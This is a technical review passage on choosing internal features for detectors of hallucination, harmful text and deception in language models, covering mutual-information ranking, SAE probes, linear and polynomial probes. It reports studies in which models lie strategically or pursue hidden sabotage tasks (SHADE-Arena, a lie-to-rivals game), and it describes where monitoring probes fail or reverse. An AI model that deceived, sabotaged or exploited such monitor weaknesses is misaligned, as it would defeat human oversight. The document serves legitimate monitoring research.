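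Brown and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how similar the selected sets are when the data change slightly. For two sets of k features from a pool of n, with r features in common, they used Kuncheva's index:

C = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap no more than chance would produce. Two sets of ten that share eight features score 0.79 if the pool has 256 features, but only 0.13 if it has 13, because sets of ten from such a small pool must overlap heavily. Ranking was the most stable criterion, followed by JMI, whose averaging smooths out errors in the individual estimates. MIFS and CIFE were among the least stable.

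With only 20 to 140 training examples, mRMR, JMI and CMIM still beat MIFS and CIFE, while ranking fell sometimes in the better group and sometimes in the worse. The pattern was less clear on five cancer datasets with 60 to 96 examples and up to 9,712 features. On the leukaemia data, the best and worst criteria differed by only three misclassified patients. Brown and colleagues suggest starting with ranking when data are this scarce, because it is stable. Simple methods also did well in the competition, where Guyon and colleagues found that several high-ranking groups selected features using only single-feature scores such as correlation coefficients. The winners often used single-feature significance tests to cut the pool to a few hundred features before training a more flexible model.

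### Friedman's formulas

The ideal score did badly in Brown and colleagues' tests because they could not estimate it well. Wollstadt and colleagues made estimation easier by using 1,000 samples, pools of only nine or ten features, and an estimator that uses distances between neighbouring points instead of bins. At each step, their algorithm finds the candidate with the highest conditional mutual information (CMI) and adds it if its score is significantly higher than scores from shuffled data, in which any link to the target is accidental. When the best candidate fails this test, the algorithm stops adding features and starts pruning. It finds the selected feature that adds least to the others, removes it if its contribution is not significant, and repeats until every remaining feature passes.

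The procedure was run 100 times on each simulated model, then again with plain mutual information instead of conditional mutual information (CMI) as the selection score.

| Model | True features | Irrelevant or redundant features | True features found by CMI | Found by plain mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman I | 5 | 5 | 100% | 81.0% |
| Friedman II | 4 | 6 | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Friedman III | 4 | 6 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
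| Runge | 7 | 2 | 99.6% | 54.7% |

The first Friedman model adds up several separate effects:

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise

All the inputs are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In many runs, plain mutual information missed X₃ or X₅, each of which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in Y before noise is added. CMI found them because it scores a feature after removing the variation that the selected features explain. For example, once the other four useful features are known, the remaining variation in Y comes only from X₅ and the noise. This is the same noise-cancelling effect as before, but here each useful feature acts as noise for the others.

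Least angle regression, a linear method that builds a weighted sum one feature at a time, could not distinguish X₃ from an irrelevant feature. The curve in X₃ rises equally on both sides of 0.5, so its best straight-line fit is flat.

The 50.5% in the second model looks like a failure, but is mostly a problem with counting true features. The formula is

Y = √( X₁² + (X₂X₃ − 1/(X₂X₄))² ) + noise

where X₁ runs from 0 to 100, X₂ from about 126 to 1,759, X₃ from 0 to 1 and X₄ from 1 to 11. The product X₂X₃ is typically in the hundreds. The term containing X₄ never exceeds 0.008, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so no method could detect X₄ from 1,000 samples. X₁ usually changes the output by only a few units. CMI reliably selected X₂ and X₃ and left out the other two. When Wollstadt and colleagues tested every possible subset with a nearest-neighbour predictor, that pair gave the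 most accurate predictions. Plain mutual information found more of the nominally true features because it sometimes added X₁, but it also let in more irrelevant ones.

The third model puts the same ingredients inside an arctangent:

Y = arctan( (X₂X₃ − 1/(X₂X₄)) / X₁ ) + noise

This is the almost purely synergistic model from earlier, on which both searches found almost nothing. That result is weak evidence about synergy because the noise is so large. The output has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 before noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so all four features together can give at most about 0.07 bits of information about Y. X₄ again has practically no effect. A cleaner test would keep the formula and reduce the noise until some subset of features predicted Y well.

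### Sums, products and synergy

Runge and colleagues designed their 2015 model to defeat simple searches. The target depends on three features multiplied together and four added together:

Y = 2Z₁Z₂Z₃ + 0.4(W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + W₄) + noise

All seven are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two other features, X₁ and X₂, are noisy sums of the W features and add no information about the target once the W features are known. The original is a time series, in which the inputs precede the target. The designers expected the Z features to be informative only together, so that a search using plain mutual information would miss them.

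Wollstadt and colleagues found the opposite. Each Z feature was individually more informative than any W feature, and both searches usually selected the three Z features first. CMI then found the W features, while plain mutual information often missed them and selected X₁ or X₂ instead. This is because each W feature accounts for only 3% of the variation in Y at the start, but for 18% of the remaining variation once the three Z features are known, and 39% once the other W features are known too. CMI's large advantage on this model therefore came mainly from finding weak, ordinary features that stronger ones had masked.

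Finding the four W features did not improve prediction much. A nearest-neighbour predictor did best with the three Z features alone and had a comparable error when the W features were added. Finding a high share of the true features helps someone who wants to understand what drives a target, but it does not guarantee a more accurate detector.

In a separate experiment, Wollstadt and colleagues added or multiplied two inputs, varying the weights, noise levels and input distributions. Both operations produced synergy and redundant information, both of which peaked when the inputs had equal weight. Multiplication did not by itself produce especially strong synergy. The researchers compare addition to the exclusive-or logic gate and multiplication to AND. For two fair coins, exclusive-or gives one bit of synergy, while AND gives between 0.19 and 0.5 bits, depending on the measure of redundant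 information.

The inputs in that experiment were never negative, however, and the logarithm of a product of positive numbers is the sum of their logarithms, so similar results for the two operations are unsurprising. Inputs that can take either sign behave differently. In the Runge model, the product is near zero when Z₁ is near zero, and tends to be large in size when Z₁ is large in either direction. Mutual information detects this change in spread. But the average of Y stays at zero whatever the value of Z₁, so least angle regression gave the Z features almost no weight.

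The sign of the product depends on whether an odd or even number of the three Z features are negative, which is the three-coin parity from earlier. With a numerical target such as Y, a search can use the size of the product to find the Z features. If the label recorded only whether the product was positive, the sizes would not help, and any one or two of the Z features would carry 0 bits about the label.

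## How internal features are chosen for detectors in practice

Nobody has a list of the useful features in a language model, so researchers judge a selection of features by how well a classifier can use them to predict the label on new examples. Early work of this kind dealt with grammar rather than misbehaviour and included greedy search among its methods.

### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

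*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) looked for the neurons in which BERT, an early language model, represents properties such as tense, number and gender. The neurons were the 768 numbers that the model's last layer produces for each word. The paper used forward selection, adding at each step the neuron that most raised the log-likelihood of the labels on held-out data. By Brown and colleagues' derivation, this criterion is the ideal score, except that its probabilities come from a fitted probe, so the score also falls when the probe fits badly.

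With an ordinary probe, the search would be slow. Selecting 50 of 768 neurons means scoring about 37,000 sets, each with its own trained probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining by using Gaussian distributions. For each value of the label, such as past or present tense, they estimated the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. To score a subset, they kept its means and covariances and dropped the rest, which gives the right Gaussian for that subset immediately. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label value v:

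p(v | x) ∝ p(v) N(x; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

Here x holds the values of the selected neurons, and μᵥ and Σᵥ are their means and covariances among words with label v.

Because each label value has its own covariances, the probe can use some signals that no single neuron carries. Suppose two neurons have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both tenses, but their correlation is 0.9 in the past tense and −0.9 in the present. Neither neuron has any relevance alone. For the pair, the log of the ratio between the two densities is

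2ρx₁x₂ / (1 − ρ²), with ρ = 0.9

If the tenses are equally common, the probe predicts the past tense whenever the two values have the same sign, and is right 86% of the time. Logistic regression on the same neurons would give both neurons a weight of zero. If the two tenses shared one covariance matrix, the product term would cancel and the Gaussian probe would be linear too. It could still use a noise-cancelling neuron, but not a change in correlation.

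The search is still greedy, so both neurons in this example score zero at the first step. A Gaussian also captures only means and pairwise covariances, which are the same in both classes when the label is the parity of three coins. Real activations are often not Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two dimensions of fastText, an older set of word vectors, that help distinguish singular from plural in Portuguese. Their probe did not favour this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution.

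Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough on average to capture a reasonable amount of the information, and further neurons added less and less. FastText needed about 10. For some properties, the estimated information fell as neurons were added, although true mutual information cannot. The researchers attribute this to neurons that the Gaussian model describes poorly.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) kept the greedy search but replaced the Gaussian with one classifier trained on many random subsets of neurons, with the others set to zero. This classifier generally recovered more information than the Gaussian from the same neurons. Nonlinear versions did only modestly better than linear ones, which suggests that BERT's grammatical signals seldom depend on nonlinear combinations of neurons.

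### Sparse probing

Many later studies score each neuron once and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to k neurons, to detect over 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their simplest methods ranked neurons by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, by mutual information with the label, or by the size of their weights in a larger probe, and kept the top k.

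They also proposed two methods that consider neurons together. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, and repeats with a smaller k. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best k neurons for a linear classifier and, when k is small, can produce a proof that the chosen set is optimal. This second method still shares a weakness of greedy selection because, to save time, the researchers first discarded all but the neurons with the largest mean differences between classes. A noise-cancelling neuron has the same mean in both classes, so this filter removes it before the exact search begins. The proof of optimality covers only the neurons that passed the filter.

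The number of neurons needed to detect a property varied widely. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to properties such as whether a text is Python code. In early layers, detecting the phrase "social security" took several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Such neurons are more useful together, but each is somewhat informative alone, so ranking neurons individually can find them.

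Gurnee and colleagues expected that a dedicated neuron might distinguish true from false completions of factual statements, but sparse probes did poorly on this task too. Accuracy kept rising until k reached about 1,024, where it was 90% on the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood. The result is a reason not to expect a lie detector to work with only twenty neurons. Hundreds of weak signals that each carry a little information would produce the same pattern, so the result is not evidence of synergy.

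### SAE features against dense probes

SAEs might gather such scattered signals into a few features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the open model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked SAE features by difference in mean activation, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with dense probes, which use all of a layer's activations and so need no selection.

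In a stricter comparison than usual, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from dense probes alone and then from dense and SAE probes together. With both available, they chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not help on average when there were few training examples or one class was rare. SAE probes did no better than dense probes when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language.

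Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain the small advantage that an earlier study found for SAE probes. An SAE probe that used each feature's highest value across the prompt won on 19.6% of datasets when the dense probes used only the last token. When the dense probes could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probe won on 8.7%.

These results do not separate the quality of SAE features from the quality of the selection. The ranking by mean difference drops any feature that is useful only alongside others, and the SAE probes improved as the number of features grew. The experiment does not show whether 16 features chosen with JMI would have done better than the 16 with the largest mean differences.

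The short lists of features made some faults easy to see. AUC, the usual score in this field, is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Another had an AUC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Ranking features by relevance does not separate such accidental correlations from real signals. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the punctuation problem with a dense probe, so the advantage of the short lists here is convenience.

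SAE detectors have since done well on particular tasks. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.93 for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model, and 0.80 on trivia questions outside its training distribution. Both scores are higher than those of earlier detectors, including one that used dense activations. However, these results cover only one kind of label, and the broader test favours dense probes. Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini are also dense, so they needed no feature selection.

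### Ranking by mutual information

Some work on hallucination detection uses mutual information, usually to assess one feature at a time. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) used it to pick eight neurons from a model's last layer as signs that the model was likely to hallucinate. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built a full detector on the same principle, RAGLens, which checks whether an answer contradicts or goes beyond the documents supplied with the question.

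When RAGLens uses Llama2-7B, the model processes the question, the documents and the answer, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the activations at one middle layer into about 131,000 features per token. For each feature, RAGLens keeps only the highest value anywhere in the answer. Xiong and colleagues sort these values into 50 bins, calculate each feature's mutual information with the hallucination label, and keep the top 1,000 features by this measure alone.

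The last step is a generalised additive model:

log-odds of hallucination = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(zⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a learned curve for one feature, so a feature's effect can vary with its own value but not with the values of other features. In the researchers' tests, this model did better than classifiers that can model interactions between features.

Xiong and colleagues justify taking the highest value with a formula. Suppose a feature is active on a share p₁ of the tokens in hallucinated answers and p₀ of those in faithful ones, independently from token to token. For answers of T tokens, of which a share π are hallucinated, the feature's relevance is approximately

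I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

where p̄ is the average of the two rates and Tp̄ is small. If half the answers are hallucinated, each has 100 tokens, and the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the relevance is about 0.012 bits. A small difference per token therefore adds up over a long answer. When the two rates are equal, the relevance is zero, however much the feature would reveal alongside another.

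Keeping only each feature's highest value also discards where that value occurred. Two features active on the same word produce the same summary as two active fifty words apart. If the only sign of a hallucination is that both features are active on the same word, no selection criterion applied afterwards can recover that signal.

RAGLens nevertheless performed well. With Llama2-7B, its AUC was 0.84 on the RAGTruth benchmark and 0.88 on Dolly, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best earlier method using the same model. With the larger Llama2-13B, it reached 0.90 and 0.86, compared with 0.85 and 0.84. Ranking features individually can therefore produce a useful detector. Xiong and colleagues did not try a criterion that accounts for overlap between features, so how much a better selection would add is unknown.

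Performance fell as the number of features was reduced from 1,024 to one, but it fell much more gradually with the features that had the highest mutual information than with random ones from the same 1,024. Random selection is a weak baseline, since a random ten will usually miss the strongest features. The results also don't show whether the top ten features repeat one another. Near-copies do little harm in a set of 1,000, which has room for everything else, but in a set of 20 each one takes the place of a feature that might have added information.

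Xiong and colleagues also applied the same ranking to the model's raw activations. Large sets of raw activations did about as well as large sets of SAE features, but performance dropped faster with raw activations as the sets shrank, especially on two benchmarks that each cover a single task. SAE features therefore seem better suited to a short list, even though dense probes often match or beat them when a short list isn't needed.

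A feature's relevance also depends on the data used to measure it. The table gives the AUC of Llama2-7B detectors trained on one benchmark and tested on another, with answers written by various models.

| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The detector trained on AggreFact does little better than guessing on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of tasks in each dataset. RAGTruth includes several tasks, while AggreFact and TofuEval have one each. Features that rank highly on a single task may be informative only for that task.

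### Four rankings that agree

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use only 32 SAE features to stop harmful text while a model is still writing it. They take each feature's highest value in every training example and score the feature by

s = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in each class. During use, the detector multiplies each selected feature's activation on the current token by s, adds up the results, and interrupts the model if the total passes a threshold.

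This simple sum averaged an F1 score of 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on responses, where F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The best competing detectors that work while text is being written scored 84.4 and 77.0. Taking features from layer 18 instead of layer 9 made a larger difference, raising F1 by about 20 points.

Fang and colleagues checked the selection by ranking the features in three other ways: by F1 score when a single feature acts as the trigger, by correlation with the label, and by mutual information. They found "highly consistent" rankings and took this as a sign that the selection is robust.

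All four measures score features one at a time, so their agreement is not evidence about synergy. For a feature that is either on or off, each score on a given dataset depends only on how often the feature is on in unsafe examples and how often it is on in safe ones. If the two rates are equal, the mean difference, the correlation and the mutual information are all zero, and the F1 score is no better than that of a random trigger with the same rate. The belief and assertion features from the earlier example would fail all four tests, even though together they identify every lie.

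Agreement between the measures also doesn't show whether the selected features are redundant. Two nearly identical features get similar scores under every measure, so they enter the set together, and the detector's weighted sum then counts the same evidence twice.

A second version of NExT-Guard uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can combine features, with a pool of 10,000 features. Its average F1 was slightly lower, at 90.4 on prompts and 82.0 on responses, but the forest's training labels make this a poor test of whether combining features helps. Fang and colleagues had no labels for individual tokens, so they marked a token as harmful if the whole text was unsafe and at least one of three top-ranked features was active on it. The forest therefore learned largely to predict when any of those three features would be active in unsafe text.

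Language is one influence that a safety monitor might need to cancel. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, analysed safety features in three open models and eight languages. For each layer and language, they ranked SAE features by mutual information with a label for harmful responses, multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on which class had the higher mean activation, and kept the top five. In the Llama and Qwen models, these features changed the activations in directions similar to those of features that identify the language, most strongly in the late layers, where the safety signal also peaked. In Gemma, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. Suppressing safety features could also change the language of the model's response.

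If a safety feature's activation depends partly on language, a language feature could act as a noise-cancelling feature in a multilingual monitor. Ranking features within a single language cannot reveal this role, because the language never changes. Ranking them across all languages would also miss it if harmful responses were equally common in each. Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not build a detector, so whether a language feature would improve one remains untested.

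### Penalised regression

None of these studies selects features with mRMR, JMI or CMIM, although a detector that does so could easily exist in a less visible paper. The main alternative to single-feature ranking is penalised regression, which fits a weight for every candidate while charging for large weights:

minimise: prediction loss + λ Σ |wⱼ|

An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights are selected. The elastic net, a variant, also penalizes squared weights. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) used it to rank 9,984 BERT neurons. The top 400 identified parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all 9,984. A harder syntactic task needed about 1,500 neurons.

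Recent work on hallucinations takes a similar approach. *H-Neurons* (2025) compared classifiers built on a sparse subset of neurons with classifiers built on random neurons. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), on medical hallucinations, used both main approaches, ranking neurons by individual AUC and separately fitting an L1-penalised regression to all of them.

Penalised regression fits all the weights together, so a feature's weight depends on what the others already explain, even though the method has no explicit redundancy term. It can therefore keep a feature that is irrelevant on its own. In the earlier noise-cancelling example, X₂ measures the disturbance in X₁. If both features have the same variance, an L1-penalised linear regression gives X₂ a nonzero weight only when the penalty strength λ is below about 41% of the value at which X₁ enters the model.

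No choice of λ helps with the belief and assertion features, because the best linear weights for both are zero. Penalised regression avoids mRMR's penalty on useful partners that overlap, but in its usual linear form it misses pairs of this kind, as ranking does. It also loses its advantage with noise-cancelling features if a single-feature filter is applied first. Kantamneni and colleagues used an L1 penalty, but only on features that had already passed the ranking by mean difference.

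A filter applied after selection can also remove useful features. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) used the elastic net to find neurons linked to invented references. Because neighbouring neurons were highly correlated, a single fit gave unstable selections, so the researchers repeated it on resampled data and kept neurons chosen in more than 60% of the runs. They then kept only neurons with positive weights, because they wanted to intervene on neurons that promote hallucination. This is reasonable for an intervention, but a monitor built the same way could lose features that cancel noise. In the example above, the detector has to subtract X₂ from X₁, so X₂ has a negative weight and the filter would remove it.

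## Whether the signals worth monitoring lie in combinations

The failures of greedy selection matter for monitoring only if the signs of lying, sabotage or harmful requests depend on several features together. Direct measurements of synergy about a misbehaviour label are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from comparing simple classifiers with more flexible ones, and these comparisons are easy to misread.

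### An additive model against interacting ones

Xiong and colleagues ranked SAE features by individual relevance for RAGLens, their hallucination detector, and compared four classifiers on the selected features. Logistic regression adds up the features with fixed weights, and an additive model adds up one learned curve per feature. A neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, can also learn interactions, in which one feature's effect depends on another's value. The additive model consistently beat logistic regression and also did better than the neural network and XGBoost. Xiong and colleagues conclude that single features often have curved effects, but that adding up their contributions is enough.

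The ranking limits what this result can show, because the trees can learn interactions only between features that pass it. A feature that is informative only in combination has no individual relevance, so it passes only by chance. RAGLens keeps about 1,000 of 131,000 features. If noise alone decided the ranks of two such features, both would be kept about once in 17,000 times.

The test therefore covers only interactions among features that are each informative alone. It is still useful for rarely active features, because each feature in a pair is usually somewhat informative alone even when the label is their exclusive-or. It provides almost no information about interactions among features that are active about half the time.

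An additive model can also use some kinds of synergy. For example, a noise-cancelling feature has no relevance by itself, but the model can subtract it from its partner. The additive model's success is therefore evidence against strong interactions, but not against joint information in general. Flexible classifiers must also estimate more from the same examples, so they can perform worse than a simpler model even when a weak interaction exists.

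### How well linear probes detect deception

Linear probes on a whole layer avoid the filtering problem because they use every activation. If they detect misbehaviour well, there is little need to model interactions in a monitor that reads that layer.

Some linear probes have detected deception very well in tests. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports that these probes reached an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 on held-out strategic deception. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a linear probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject and tested it on other subjects. With 12 facts each from geography, science and history, the AUC was 1.000 for every pair of subjects. However, the lies shared a template, so the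 probe may have learned the template instead of the deception.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last response contains a statement it believes to be false, and trained four kinds of probe on them. They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task for a user while following instructions to complete a hidden one. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that reads only the agent's actions. On most of the larger models, the linear probes were within 0.05 of the most elaborate ones.

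Linear probes can fail badly when the data changes. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after further reinforcement learning of the models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms on honest responses even in simple scenarios. The choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

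Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that useful signals can lie in combinations of features. A single universal probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. If the best probe depends on the type of deception, a feature that identifies the type is useful alongside the probes. By itself, that feature could carry no information about whether the model is lying, for example if lies were equally common in every type, and ranking features individually would then discard it. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because a real monitor would have to identify the type itself.

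An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank examples in reverse order. Jayabahu shows how this can happen without any loss of information. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, and training rewards the model for telling an ally the truth about the bit and lying about it to a rival. He fitted a linear probe to predict the bit from the model's activations in conversations with allies. The probe's AUC on rival conversations was 0.006 at the final layer of a Gemma model that lied on every rival trial he evaluated. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

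The true bit and the answer that the task prescribes always match in conversations with allies and always differ in conversations with rivals, so the prescribed answer is the exclusive-or of the truth and the user's role. Training labels from conversations with allies cannot separate the two, and a probe that learns the prescribed answer looks perfect until the role changes. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that a probe can fail because of its training data rather than because the signal is missing.

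### The gain from interaction terms

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested interactions directly by extending the linear probe with products of activations:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The z's are a layer's activations, averaged over the prompt. The second sum covers pairs, and further terms cover groups of up to five. Each order of the polynomial uses 64 learned weighted sums, raised to the matching power. This takes about 320,000 weights per order, whereas a separate weight for every pair among 5,000 activations would take 25 million. Training starts with the linear probe, freezes it, and adds one order at a time, so each later term only corrects the earlier ones.

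The task was to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples, many of them written to evade detection. The table gives F1 scores on the test set. The bilinear probe uses only pairwise products, and the neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Neural network | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
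| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, although testing both probes on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. On Qwen, the polynomial's lead fell from 1.85 points on validation data to nearly zero on the test set. Some of the gain may also come from a curved response to a single direction in the activations rather than from a combination of signals.

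Interactions can help more in particular cases than they do on average. Oldfield and colleagues report that, on some models, using interactions raises accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. A developer worried about one of those categories would have a reason to use interactions.

Those interactions might be hard to fit into a short list, though. The polynomial up to second order gave a score of 18.11 to a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb. Two of the most influential pairs of neurons each contributed 0.005, so it would take 200 pairs of that strength to move the score by 1. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations are dense and hard for people to interpret, and suggest building the polynomials on SAE features instead.

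Deception detection shows a more striking gain on one model, Kimi K3. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' SHADE-Arena test, the type of probe made little difference for most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probes had an AUC of 0.89, small neural networks that read the same token and layers reached 0.94, and two probes that combine information across many tokens and layers both reached 0.98.

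The first 0.05 of that gain must come from a nonlinear reading of the same activations. The other 0.04 could come from the extra data the longer-range probes receive, their more flexible way of combining it, or both. One of these probes uses the covariance between activations across tokens, so it can detect signals that change together. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because Kimi K3 keeps its earlier written reasoning in the conversation. They kept another model's reasoning in the same way, but this did not reproduce the gap, so its cause is unclear.

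### Synergy about the model's own future

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures synergy inside language models. The researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, except in one model, where they used expert modules instead. They reduced each head's output to a single number, the length of its output vector, and recorded this number over 100 generated tokens for a range of prompts.

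For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the current pair of numbers provides about the pair at the next token, and split that information into parts. They defined synergy as the part that is available only from both heads together, at both the current token and the next. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over its partners, ranked the heads on each, and ordered them by the difference between the two ranks. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In a model with saved checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

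When the researchers then switched off the most synergistic heads first, the model's output changed more than when they switched heads off in random order. In another test, they added noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell further than when they added it to random or redundant heads. These results show that the synergistic heads matter to the model's performance, but synergy may not be the reason, because those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may be important for other reasons. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help separate these explanations.

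The synergy here is information about the heads' own next activity, not about misbehaviour. Suppose two heads each switch on and off at random, but whether they match stays fixed throughout a response. Neither head alone helps predict the next step, but together they give 1 bit about it, and that bit may have nothing to do with lying. Conversely, if the values in the earlier example of belief and assertion were drawn afresh for every statement, they would give no information about the next statement, but together they would identify every lie.

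Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, define emergence in terms of synergy about task-relevant outcomes, and note that the study of attention heads covers only pairs. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used a different target. They measured the information that consecutive written steps provide about the final answer to a problem. If one step computes 3x and the next computes 2y, both are needed to determine 3x + 2y. For a monitor, the corresponding measurement would use internal features as the sources and the misbehaviour label as the target.

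### When the model combines the features itself

The main reply to worries about joint signals is that a model that uses a combination of features may compute it and store the result as a single feature. A monitor that reads a later layer would then find that feature informative, even if the two earlier features it was computed from were uninformative on their own.

This takes very little machinery. For two features a and b that are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) is active only when both are. The exclusive-or is then a weighted sum:

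a ⊕ b = a + b − 2 × neuron

If a model stored the mismatch between belief and assertion like this, that feature would carry all 0.286 bits of information about lying in the earlier example, so even plain ranking would select it first.

Researchers have debated whether models represent exclusive-ors of features without a specific reason. In 2024, Marks set out to refute Rohin Shah's claim that a model with linear features for a and b will usually have one for their exclusive-or too, even if it seems to have no use for it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, he reports that his experiments supported the claim. This surprised him, partly because 50 features have about 10¹⁵ exclusive-ors, counting those that combine more than two features, which is far more than a model could learn individually.

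One objection to that argument is that the exclusive-ors may be accidental. A reply to the post suggests that features interfere with each other when a model computes many of them with the same neurons. A neuron that helps compute both a and b responds less to a when b has already pushed it close to its limit. The output for a then depends slightly on b, and a linear probe can use this dependence to recover the exclusive-or.

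Accidental exclusive-ors would probably help dense probes more than SAEs. A dense probe trained on many examples could add up their faint traces across thousands of activations, but an SAE is trained to be sparse, so it would probably not give a faint trace its own feature. The traces could also mislead a linear probe for a. If b is constant in the training data, the probe may partly learn a ⊕ b, whose relation to a reverses when b changes. Jayabahu's reversed probes are consistent with this, with the user's role as b, but his experiments do not establish that this is the mechanism.

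The FIBS transcripts are stronger evidence that models combine facts relevant to lying, although Hollinsworth and colleagues did not present them as a test of this. About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. "Yes" is a lie if the earlier answer was deceptive, and "No" is a lie if it was honest. The label is therefore an exclusive-or of the earlier answer's honesty and the reply.

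To score an agent, the researchers fill in each reply in turn and subtract one probe score from the other. If the activations held the earlier honesty and the reply only as separate linear features, changing the reply would shift a linear probe's weighted sum by the same amount in every transcript, and the difference would carry no information. But the linear probes had an AUC of 0.89 even on Kimi K3, where they lagged furthest behind, so the models must have combined what happened earlier with the reply by the layers these probes read.

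In a second version of his game, Jayabahu tracked across layers a relation that the model has to work out. The prompt never states the secret bit. It gives two quantities, one high and one low, and a rule that sets the bit to 1 either when the first is larger or when it is smaller. The bit is the exclusive-or of the quantities' order and the rule's direction. In a Gemma model, a linear probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When he fitted a probe on two wordings of the problem and tested it on two others, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on. A Qwen model gave a similar result, but two tests on a Llama model reached only 0.87 and 0.96 at the final layer.

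These probes show that the combined value can be read from the model's activations, but they do not show that the model uses it. In the first version of the game, pushing the Gemma model's activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful. Being able to read the value may be enough for detection alone, but a signal that the model does not use could disappear with further training.

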